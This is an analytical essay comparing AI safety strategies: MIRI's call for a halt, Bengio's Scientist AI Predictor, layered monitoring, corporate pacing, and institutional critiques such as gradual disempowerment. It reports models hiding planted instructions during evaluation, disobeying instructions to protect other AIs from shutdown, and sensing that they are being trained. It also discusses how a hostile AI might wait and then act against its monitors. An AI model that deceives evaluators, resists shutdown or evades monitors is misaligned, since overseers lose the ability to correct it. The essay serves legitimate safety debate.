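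MIRI also thinks more tests wouldn't help much, because you can't find out whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. It cites Anthropic's January 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents", in which an AI with secret instructions hid them during evaluations and made clumsy calculations about when to lie. The experiment is evidence that a hidden tendency can survive evaluation. Because researchers planted the instructions, it isn't evidence that training would create such a tendency on its own.

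The essay also quotes OpenAI, which said in July 2023 that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because they relied on human supervision and people couldn't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI set up a team to look for better techniques and disbanded it ten months later, amid mass resignations. MIRI thinks alignment work could take several generations of researchers. It wants governments to prepare an "off switch" now, by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a few monitored sites and deciding in advance who can order a shutdown.

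MIRI is right that tests of behaviour can't separate a friendly system from a hostile one that is waiting for a chance to act. It is much less clear how often training would produce a hostile system. Evolution is a single precedent, and MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than evolution. Good behaviour isn't evidence against the essay's conclusion, since both kinds of system would show it. MIRI's very high estimate of the risk therefore rests more on theory than on observation.

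### The quirks of current models

Liron Shapira, who runs the show Doom Debates, is more dismissive in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble* (2026), calling most safety research "psychoanalysis". By this he means that researchers invent scenarios that bring out a model's personality, or trace how small parts of its network produce particular behaviour, and hope to learn what more powerful models will do.

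Shapira thinks they won't learn it, and compares AI to early computers. The oddities of vacuum tubes and relays affected what those machines did, so engineers had to study them. Nobody now predicts what a computer will do by studying how electricity behaves in its transistors. Shapira expects AI to mature in the same way in less than ten years. The important fact about an AI system would then be that it steers outcomes better than people do, and the quirks that researchers now catalogue in Claude would predict nothing. He accepts that studying these quirks helps to predict the next couple of generations of models.

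The analogy leaves out the program, which determines what a computer does in a way that its transistors don't. The nearest thing to a program in Shapira's mature AI is the goal it pursues, which would presumably still come from training. One reader of the essay restated the argument in a way that allows for this. If a capable system is a general engine that someone could point at any goal, then safety depends on making sure it can only be pointed at the right ones. On this version, research into how training instils goals still matters for safety, but research into personality does not.

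Shapira also writes that nobody is working on how to stay in control of something that steers outcomes better than people do. This is an exaggeration. MIRI has long worked on the problem, and Bengio's LawZero is trying to build a very capable AI that doesn't steer outcomes at all.

### Safe by design

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger to "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and may be unable to detect. They think it comes from training models to imitate human writing, which carries human drives with it, and from then rewarding them for answers that people like. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that models have disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown, which he finds much easier to explain as imitation of people than as a strategy for getting rewards.

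LawZero's alternative is called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal, argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and restrict the means.

The core of the system is a Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Before training, software relabels most of the text as records of what people said, so "The Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote that the Earth is flat". Only things like measurements, proofs and program outputs appear as plain facts. The Predictor then has to explain why the person wrote it, which requires it to assign a probability to the Earth being flat. A thousand more flat-Earth posts needn't raise that probability much, because a group with a shared false belief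 explains the posts better than a flat Earth would. A user can later ask how likely it is that the Earth is flat, whereas an ordinary chatbot learns what a person would say.

The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a preference for simple explanations and updating it on all the data. Training scores the Predictor only on how close its answer is to this probability, not on what happens after someone uses the answer. This property is called consequence invariance.

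They illustrate it with a point that moves left or right one step at a time, where publishing a forecast changes the odds of the next step. If a consequence-invariant Predictor's forecasts pulled the point towards position 5 on one side of zero, they would have to pull equally towards −5 on the other, so they couldn't steer the point to 5 from every position. They note that this symmetry doesn't prevent steering towards zero.

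Separate code that people can audit handles any action, such as a web search. Before releasing an answer, this code gets the Predictor's estimates of how likely a specified harm is with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, for example, multiplies the odds by about ten.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would push the risk of a chosen harm above a set threshold even with these checks in place:

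chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Randomly initialised Predictors are first sorted into groups with similar training scores. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The paper argues that *R* is likely to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In its example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

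Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. If a single flaw made the Predictor underrate every risk of this kind, all 10,000 mistakes could occur together, and the share might be nearer one in 100. According to the paper, its theorem doesn't assume independence, but without independence *R* could be much larger than the example suggests. The paper also argues that *C* should be small, because training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. This argument is plausible but doesn't prove that *C* is small. Neither number can be computed directly in practice. Testers could refute a low estimate of *R* by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none would not confirm it.

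The guarantee covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. People also have to specify the harm, and the authors say a definition that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think their own definition can be imperfect because it affects only the final check, not what the Predictor learns.

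Testing all this requires a trained system, which LawZero has yet to present. In December 2026 it still described Scientist AI as in development. Its published case for the design is theoretical, but it also lists an experiment by Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues on existing language models. They disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models of 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used one of these disturbances, called dropout, during training, so a model might be able to learn that it is in training. The experiment supports Bengio's complaint about patches more than it supports his alternative.

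LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*). A grant from the Gates Foundation helped take the total above $35 million that August (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). The chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent built on these principles would probably need as much computing power as the leading models, more than a small non-profit could provide.

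Bengio plans to build the agent eventually, because customers want one. A separately trained agent could learn to find actions that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe, so he would train the two together and keep the agent away from cases where the Predictor's estimates are uncertain. The first version will be a "scrappy" Predictor that companies can add to their existing monitors, and the mathematics probably won't apply to it. He hopes it will reduce the risk enough to leave time for the rest of the plan. LawZero's first product would therefore be mitigation, although Bengio started from the view that patching isn't good enough.

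He says that nobody can guarantee patching will work or that it will fail, and that he won't accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying, so somebody should try a different method. This position is much easier to defend than Shapira's. It supports funding LawZero, but not stopping ordinary safety research.

### Layers of defence

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks there will be no single solution to AI safety (*Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, 2025). His model is computer security, where defenders rely on several imperfect layers so that one may stop what another misses. Writing in January 2025, before LawZero existed, he argued against the hope that an AI researcher would discover how to align AI before powerful agents came into wide use.

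His first reason is that companies are releasing AI gradually and unevenly, so other systems will already be doing dangerous jobs by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists. His second is that even a brilliant discovery is of little use without the means to apply it. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, does little good unless its makers can already send out secure updates. Researchers knew in 1996 about weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data is intact, and had practical attacks by 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

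He also doesn't expect safety to improve on its own. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per distance travelled took 50 years to fall a hundredfold. AI developers don't have 50 years, and an AI system can go wrong in many more ways than a flight can.

Barak puts detection ahead of refusal among the layers. An attacker has to get past refusal only once to obtain a forbidden answer, but has to escape good monitoring on every attempt. If a model wrongly answers 5% of dangerous requests, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. If a monitor catches 5% of attempts, that person has a 92% chance of being caught at least once.

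This works well against a person the police can arrest. MIRI, however, is worried about a superintelligence that hides its abilities until it can strike decisively and prepares many plans at once, only one of which has to work. Barak denies that such a superintelligence must be fatal to humanity, and one of his six points is headed "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence." If he is right, people can learn from their failures and add layers of protection, as they did in aviation.

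The layers also have to fail separately. Three layers that each miss one dangerous action in ten will together miss one in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same actions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how far alignment techniques share failures. Shared failures certainly look like a problem when a company uses a model to monitor copies of itself. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, said that Anthropic had done this with its model Mythos, and asked why a company that didn't trust Mythos would trust it as a monitor.

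A monitor built on different principles would be less likely to share the model's faults, so Bengio's Predictor would be a natural addition to Barak's layers. *AI Safety* (2026) also treats Scientist AI and controls on the wider system as complementary, and suggests using other, partly independent controls to check the Predictor's judgements.

Barak's deeper disagreement with Shapira is about what carries over from one generation of models to the next. Barak assumes that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of present ones, which would let researchers develop and test safety techniques on current models. He doubts that a technique with no sign of working now will work later. Shapira expects a break between present and future systems. Researchers could test part of this by applying a fix developed on one generation, unchanged, to the next and comparing the failure rates. Repeated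 failure would count against Barak's view. Success would be weaker evidence for it, because Shapira already expects current methods to help for another generation or two, and MIRI says that the important test comes only with a superintelligence.

Barak wants AI systems to follow detailed specifications and to interpret any unclear parts as ordinary people would. He admits that nobody yet knows how to make the systems do this reliably, particularly when an adversary controls some of what they read.

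### Careful building

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. The risks will never be zero, he writes, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small." Whether criminals can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how well its developers test them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI.

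Anthropic's strategy follows from this. If one company shows that responsible practices are possible, others may copy them, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He says he encourages this by asking recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then take much more interest in it. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

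Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If rivals copy both its standards and its speed, he thinks the world has made a poor bargain.

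The complaint seems fair. Amodei gives good reasons to believe that careful developers face a lower risk than careless ones, but it doesn't follow that they can make the risk very small. That depends on whether there is a method that works when applied carefully. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's confidence.

Amodei could answer that his list of choices includes holding a system back, and that he has said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That answer saves his argument but changes it, because being careful then means waiting wherever no reliable method exists. Amodei has moved some way towards this position by calling for the whole industry to slow down.

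## The view that the root cause is who controls AI and what they are paid to do

Another group of critics thinks the main danger would remain even if Amodei is right and a careful company builds a superintelligence that does exactly what its developers intend. Somebody would still own the system, and investors, customers or a government would reward the owner for using it in certain ways. Gebru and her co-authors made this kind of argument about harms that AI already causes, and others apply it to catastrophes.

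### Permanent work for institutions

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that safety is a permanent job for institutions. He was criticising the idea of one decisive moment after which AI will have either destroyed humanity or solved its problems. He reasons that if AI transforms the world and people survive, either one coalition will control the technology or it will spread. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely, since no country managed to dominate the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. If AI spreads, some of the people building the most powerful systems will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

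Alignment would be enough only if the people in charge of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if the combined effects of many systems caused no catastrophe. Casper doubts both. He points out that people have virtually solved the "alignment" of nuclear technology, since it reliably makes energy or destroys cities as its users want, and that the danger of nuclear war comes from institutions. He also finds it convenient for AI companies that their proposed solution, aligned superintelligence, could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic governments. He would rather the field worked on governments' capacity to regulate AI, transparency and accountability, and preparing for disasters.

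Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that Casper was arguing against a view that hardly anyone holds. He said that he and most of the alignment researchers he could think of talk constantly about governance and AI races, and that MIRI had moved from technical research to governance. In his view, humanity must either never build superintelligence or both work out adequate safety practices and make sure the relevant people follow them. He compared this to research on dangerous viruses. The fact that some laboratories still study potential pandemic viruses under inadequate precautions doesn't mean that inventing high-security laboratories was a waste of time. One group can improve the precautions while another campaigns for their use and a third argues against doing the research at all.

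Casper answered that he did not oppose alignment solutions, but thought the leading companies and their allies gave alignment more attention than its usefulness justified. He also thought it more likely than not that existing alignment techniques were already good enough. Byrnes strongly disagreed, but called the position coherent and said it needed a separate post.

This disagreement about the state of alignment matters more than whether the two kinds of work compete. To use invented numbers, suppose that the chance of a good outcome is the chance that adequate practices exist multiplied by the chance that people follow them. If those chances are 90% and 30%, the chance of a good outcome is 27%. Adding ten percentage points to the chance that practices exist raises it to 30%, while adding ten to the chance that people follow them raises it to 36%, so the next researcher should probably work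 on institutions, as Casper says. If the chance that adequate practices exist is only 10%, the chance of a good outcome is 3%. Ten more points on practices then raise it to 6%, while ten more on compliance raise it only to 4%. The two kinds of work can therefore depend on each other and still compete for people.

Casper's optimism about alignment looks less justified after 2026, when models attacked outside systems during tests and Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But his argument about nuclear weapons doesn't depend on that optimism. If he is wrong about alignment, the world faces both the alignment problem and the problem of who controls AI and what they are paid to do.

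Another commenter thought that Casper had the order wrong. The commenter argued that systems much smarter than people would transform institutions within a few decades, and that greater intelligence can solve most failures of coordination. On this view, people need to get through a short, dangerous period in which the hard questions are largely technical. Casper suspected that this assumed a small group taking over the world, which the commenter denied. But more intelligence helps rivals cooperate only if they want to, and it would also help them compete.

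### The charge of solutionism

Pi (2025), in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, accuses the field of "techno-solutionism", the habit of looking for technical solutions to complex problems without examining the assumptions and power structures behind them. Pi's main example is the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, is bound to arrive. Researchers who assume this ask how to make AGI safe but not whether anyone should build it. The assumption can also help bring AGI about by discouraging resistance. Pi notes that societies have used treaties and ethical rules to limit research on nuclear weapons and human embryos, and how that research is used.

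Pi also argues that funding determines which questions count as safety research. When AI companies fund the research or hire the researchers, asking how to deploy AGI safely seems legitimate, but asking whether to develop it seems out of place. Even apparently independent evaluators can have conflicts of interest. Pi's example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft a California AI safety bill while running a for-profit evaluation company.

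Finally, Pi objects to leaving the decisions to experts, as happened at the UK's AI Safety Summit and at an invitation-only meeting in San Francisco. France's AI Action Summit did better by collecting over 10,000 contributions from citizens, although most of the views came from Europe and America.

The charge of treating AI as inevitable fits the fatalism that Coxon described among his former colleagues, but it doesn't fit MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, or Grace, whose list of abandoned technologies supports the same point as Pi's examples.

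In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) describes reviewing 383 peer-reviewed safety papers, published up to November 2023, with Balint Gyevnar. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested specific ways to reduce a risk. So the published field was less preoccupied with hypothetical AGI than Pi suggests, but it was at least as technical. The review leaves out blog posts and company reports that were not peer-reviewed, where much of the argument about superintelligence takes place.

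Kasirzadeh doesn't regard technical work as a distraction from governance. She wants laws that require basic safeguards, a confidential database of near misses, like aviation's, and independent bodies that audit models and check claims about them.

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, is more suspicious of the word "safety" itself. He was policy director of the research institute Data & Society and wrote two weeks after President Biden's executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which combined measures on housing and work with technical rules for the most powerful models. He understood why politicians liked a term that could unite people worried about extinction with people worried about present harms, but he feared it would also narrow what both groups could ask for.

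Chen takes his precedent from *The First Civil Right*, the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of civil rights policy. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs and defined their "right to safety" as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence seem legitimate. Policymakers turned from ending violence to modernising the police, and reformers who could not challenge the system as a whole could only argue about whether it followed fair procedures. According to Chen, these reforms served racial equality but also helped to fill America's prisons.

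He thinks "safe AI" could have a similar effect. Activists who object to companies collecting personal data or weakening workers' bargaining power may only be able to demand an audit. A company could pass every audit and continue the practice they opposed.

The comparison explains how a remedy can replace a larger demand without anyone planning it, because whoever defines the harm also limits the solutions. It doesn't show that this has happened with AI, and Chen claims only that it might. He also says that AI should be safe and credits the many people who are making it safer, but he advises against letting their work become the whole political programme.

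### Losing influence without losing control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed account of how AI could cause a catastrophe even if every system followed its instructions. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions have always needed human work and thought. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI replaces people in most roles, these institutions could keep growing and competing while having less and less reason to look after people.

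In the economy, the change would start with ordinary competition. A firm that lets AI make faster and better decisions would undercut one that requires human approval. People would also have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon take, which would make replacing workers even more attractive.

In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units a year, workers earn 60, roughly the share American workers have received for over a century. AI then makes the economy ten times larger and reduces the workers' share to 10%. They now earn 100 units, so they are richer, but their spending directs a tenth of the economy instead of more than half. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. If necessities cost three times as much, the workers' 100 units buy only as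 many necessities as 33 units did before, fewer than the 60 they used to earn could buy.

In the paper's simplified model, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do every task, so early prosperity would not be a reliable sign of safety.

States could change in a similar way. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders. The paper compares a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which needs less from its citizens and tends to be less accountable to them. An automated security service would strengthen such a government because it could spot and suppress protests early.

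The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could remove that limit. The paper's small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

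Kulveit and colleagues raise two problems with using one institution to correct another, for example by having the state regulate companies. They argue that companies can also use their wealth to influence the state, and that fixing a problem in one place may create a weakness elsewhere.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The state shares out the profits from AI | People's incomes | Their hold over the state, which no longer needs their taxes and now controls their income |
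| The state regulates AI's influence on culture | People's beliefs, from manipulation | Democratic control, because the state gains power over what citizens see and hear |
| Citizens get more direct power over the state | The state's responsiveness | Its resistance to harmful changes in culture |

This argument is a problem for the view that institutional reform addresses the root cause while technical safety only reduces harm. The paper recommends compulsory human oversight, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue, but it expects such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps". They sacrifice some of the value of AI, so companies will try to get around them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind others. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. It calls for research into how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems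 aligned with human interests, which is barely a field yet.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario contains almost no opposition. Its feedback loops, he says, all reinforce the danger, and a society that drifted into disaster without reflecting on its condition or fighting over it would be unlike any in history. People react to what they think a technology means as well as to its effects, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Fear of AI could therefore produce mass movements and serious conflict long before machines replaced most workers, and a trend might split or reverse.

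Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and they partly answer this in their passages on surveillance and protest. Strikes and protests work while employers and governments still need the people who take part, so an early backlash has a much better chance of succeeding than a late one. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a backlash, but not to expect it to succeed.

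### Reform as a defence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also put institutions at the centre, but they are more hopeful. Their chart sorts people by whether they take AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles to that change seriously. In their view, many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics accept that AI has this power but ignore the obstacles. These critics see slowing AI's progress as the main way to stay safe. Others concentrate on the obstacles and try to make the technology fit existing professions and rules.

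People who take both seriously make up the missing quadrant. Two of the three writers had already compared AI to electricity or the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials may still take years. Unlike people who stop at that point, they want to know whether regulators could make testing faster.

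They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on aligning every model or keeping models from people who would misuse them. They recommend many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one. They say the most neglected is resilience, roughly a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and that it must become central.

This position combines mitigation and reform. Resilience is mitigation because it reduces the harm from AI while development continues. But adjusting a model provides little resilience. A country may need to change its hospitals, regulators and software suppliers, which is the kind of reform that critics of mitigation ask for. Someone who blames the companies' power could therefore support the same measures as someone who only wants a defence against cyberattacks.

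It also depends on there being enough time for institutions to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues see slow-moving organisations as a source of stability, whereas Kulveit's group expects them to lose out to faster competitors. As evidence on the pace of progress, Kapoor's group reports that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had produced in an open-ended test. AI does much better on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. If AI soon becomes as good at open-ended tasks, institutions will have less time to adapt.

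### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics suspect that the companies' warnings of catastrophe are a way to gain power. Amodei acknowledges such accusations of hype and regulatory capture in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his essay calling for slower progress. Days later, Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called his remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing down. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that the motive was commercial, because spending billions on a race for the most capable models may be a poor sales pitch.

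Alexander addresses three versions of the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. The first is that companies warn about AI's dangers to advertise it, since a product powerful enough to kill everyone could surely handle office work. The second is that they want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. The third is that they want rules that leave the market to a few well-connected firms. He considers all three clearly false and adds that such plots would be very stupid.

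Besides the survey of AI researchers, he points to people who gave up money or a position to warn the public. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried, so a financial interest in AI doesn't always lead people to warn about its dangers.

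Alexander also shows that Amodei was discussing the risk with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he talked publicly about preventing an arms race between developers. This is strong evidence that he didn't invent the danger to sell Claude.

Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Like Habryka's charge of safetywashing, this argument doesn't require anyone to be insincere, since a company can believe a warning and still choose to publicise it when that is useful.

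One of Alexander's own stories supports the critics' view of incentives. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that the AI companies might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander says that Amodei led the faction that favoured safety and that Brockman's faction usually won.

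David Krueger, a co-author of the disempowerment paper, explains in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* why this might happen even among well-meaning people. Safety is expensive, and reducing the risk of extinction benefits everyone, so no company has enough reason to pay for it. Suppose a precaution costs a company $1 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected harm worldwide, including 0.5% that the company itself would have suffered. The world gains $99 billion, but the company loses $500 million. Its leaders may pay anyway, but a rival that doesn't will have more to spend on the race. Karpf (2026) makes a similar point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation.

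Vitalik Buterin would object to the concentration of power even if the companies' leaders resisted these incentives. He thinks the AI scene around San Francisco used to look for ideas that a large coalition could support and now favours plans for a small one. He writes that people outside it will naturally ask why a few people in one country should decide who gets first-class or second-class citizenship in the new world. Alexander's evidence about what Amodei believed in 2013 can't resolve their objection, because they would object equally to a company run by people they trusted.

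## The view that mitigation prevents harm now and keeps options open

Some defenders of mitigation agree with much of this criticism. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), sat on OpenAI's board for four years and joined Anthropic in 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that July, he said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development until companies could make a very strong case that it was safe to continue. He rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10, and said the risk would never become really low without government policy, because every company has to follow the same rules.

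Karnofsky still thinks companies could do many cheap things to reduce the risk, and that it would be a shame to neglect them while waiting for something bigger. He says the goal "is to make the situation better", even if it stays bad. He points out that he is not neutral, since he is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder.

### Harm that is already here

AI already harms people, and preventing some of that harm is worthwhile whatever happens later. Karnofsky worries about addiction to AI companions. A chatbot built to listen, agree and flatter could become a kind of junk food, satisfying enough to keep someone from finding a partner. He isn't sure this will happen. But a company that refused to build such a product would protect its customers even if nobody built a superintelligence. Its refusal might also help if somebody did, because a hostile AI would be much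 harder to stop if 10% of the population were completely loyal to their AI companions.

However, a small change in the risk of catastrophe can outweigh almost any present benefit. A measure that saved 10,000 lives a year would do far more expected harm than good if it also raised the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which amounts to eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Someone who believes Dai's argument about timing, or Ellen's about reputation, can therefore accept that safety work prevents harm today and still oppose it.

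But the same arithmetic supports any work that lowers the chance of extinction by that much, and neither Dai nor Ellen has measured the side effects they fear. Some work, such as making AI companions less addictive, seems unlikely to bring superintelligence any closer, so its present benefit is reason enough to do it.

### With a slowdown and without one

A slowdown is more valuable if researchers can use the time well. Carlsmith made this point in a November 2025 letter explaining why he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He wrote that many plans for restraint are ways to gain time to learn how to make AI safe.

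Suppose making the next generation of AI safe takes 20 units of research, and researchers using today's methods complete one unit a year. A five-year pause would get them a quarter of the way. If earlier safety work had given them tools that made them four times as fast, they could finish during the same pause. Karnofsky similarly thinks a slowdown ten years ago would have been worth less than one today, because people were not doing very much with the time they had.

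An advocate of a pause could reply that the pause has to start now, even if the tools come later. A very long halt might not require having the tools first, since researchers could develop them during it. Carlsmith accepts that some plans for restraint work like this, but he doesn't think people should rely entirely on them.

His argument shows that a pause and safety research are worth more together, but not which of the two would benefit more from another researcher. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, debated that question in private, revising their statements until both were satisfied. They note that both causes already receive substantial money and effort. Each persuaded the other on many points, and they ended up much closer to agreement.

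If no slowdown comes, mitigation is most of what remains. Alexander would prefer a global pause but wants a fallback plan for this reason. Mowshowitz (2026) rejects much of Alexander's case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but concedes his strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of humanity's chances of success lie in worlds without one.

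Karnofsky suggests that such a success might begin with the first AI systems of roughly human ability. These may be somewhat misaligned without all seeking power, so companies could get useful work out of them with fairly simple precautions. Ten million copies working at human speed for four months, for example, would do about 3.3 million person-years of research. Companies could use that research to work on alignment and measure risks before anyone built a superintelligence. He puts the odds that things go well at about 50/50 even if humanity remains reckless.

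He also thinks that safety research could push a hostile AI to act too early. Its best strategy would be to behave perfectly and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. But developers keep replacing their models, and the next model might not share its goals. If alignment is improving, waiting becomes riskier, and the AI might have to act while people can still stop it. A technique could therefore be useful without solving alignment.

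The plan depends on companies using those few months for safety. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use this way. At the same rate, ten million copies would do about 830,000 person-years of research in a month, but people would have very little time to check it.

A fallback can also become an excuse to carry on. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to do everything possible "to *change the circumstances*".

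### Cheap methods that rivals can copy

Karnofsky's main precedent is a campaign for cage-free eggs. When Open Philanthropy became interested in farm animals, many activists were handing out leaflets urging people to stop eating meat, and probably hoped for an eventual ban on factory farming. The foundation hired Lewis Bollard, who preferred to press companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. Sometimes ten protesters were enough to win a promise. Grocers and fast-food chains agreed because the change cost less than bad publicity would, and each promise made the next one easier to get. Companies have kept perhaps half or more of these promises, and Karnofsky thinks the campaign was probably the foundation's most successful programme.

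To repeat this with AI, somebody has to find measures that reduce the risk a lot and cost companies little. A frontier company can test them on its own products and show rivals that they don't ruin the business. One example is Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden answers. CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, still thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

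How much this helps depends on the kind of danger. Suppose five companies each account for a fifth of the risk of an accident, and a precaution halves the risk at any company that uses it. The total risk falls by 10% if only the inventor uses it and by 30% if two rivals copy it. Deliberate misuse is different, because a criminal who can't get help from three protected models can turn to the other two. Until nearly every company filters such requests, the filters may mostly change which model criminals use.

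The egg campaign also supports Karnofsky's argument better than it supports his career choice. The protesters won those promises without running an egg company. Their success is a good reason to look for cheap measures and press companies to adopt them, which people can do from outside. It is weaker evidence that whoever invents the measures should also be competing to build AI. The method also wouldn't work for a measure that would make a company lose its lead.

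### Evidence that could justify restraint

Governments are more likely to slow AI down if they have evidence of danger, and safety researchers produce much of that evidence. Those at frontier companies can watch the most capable models in tests and in ordinary use. Carlsmith lists things such companies are well placed to do, including publishing demonstrations of frightening behaviour and, if necessary, "freaking out at the right time".

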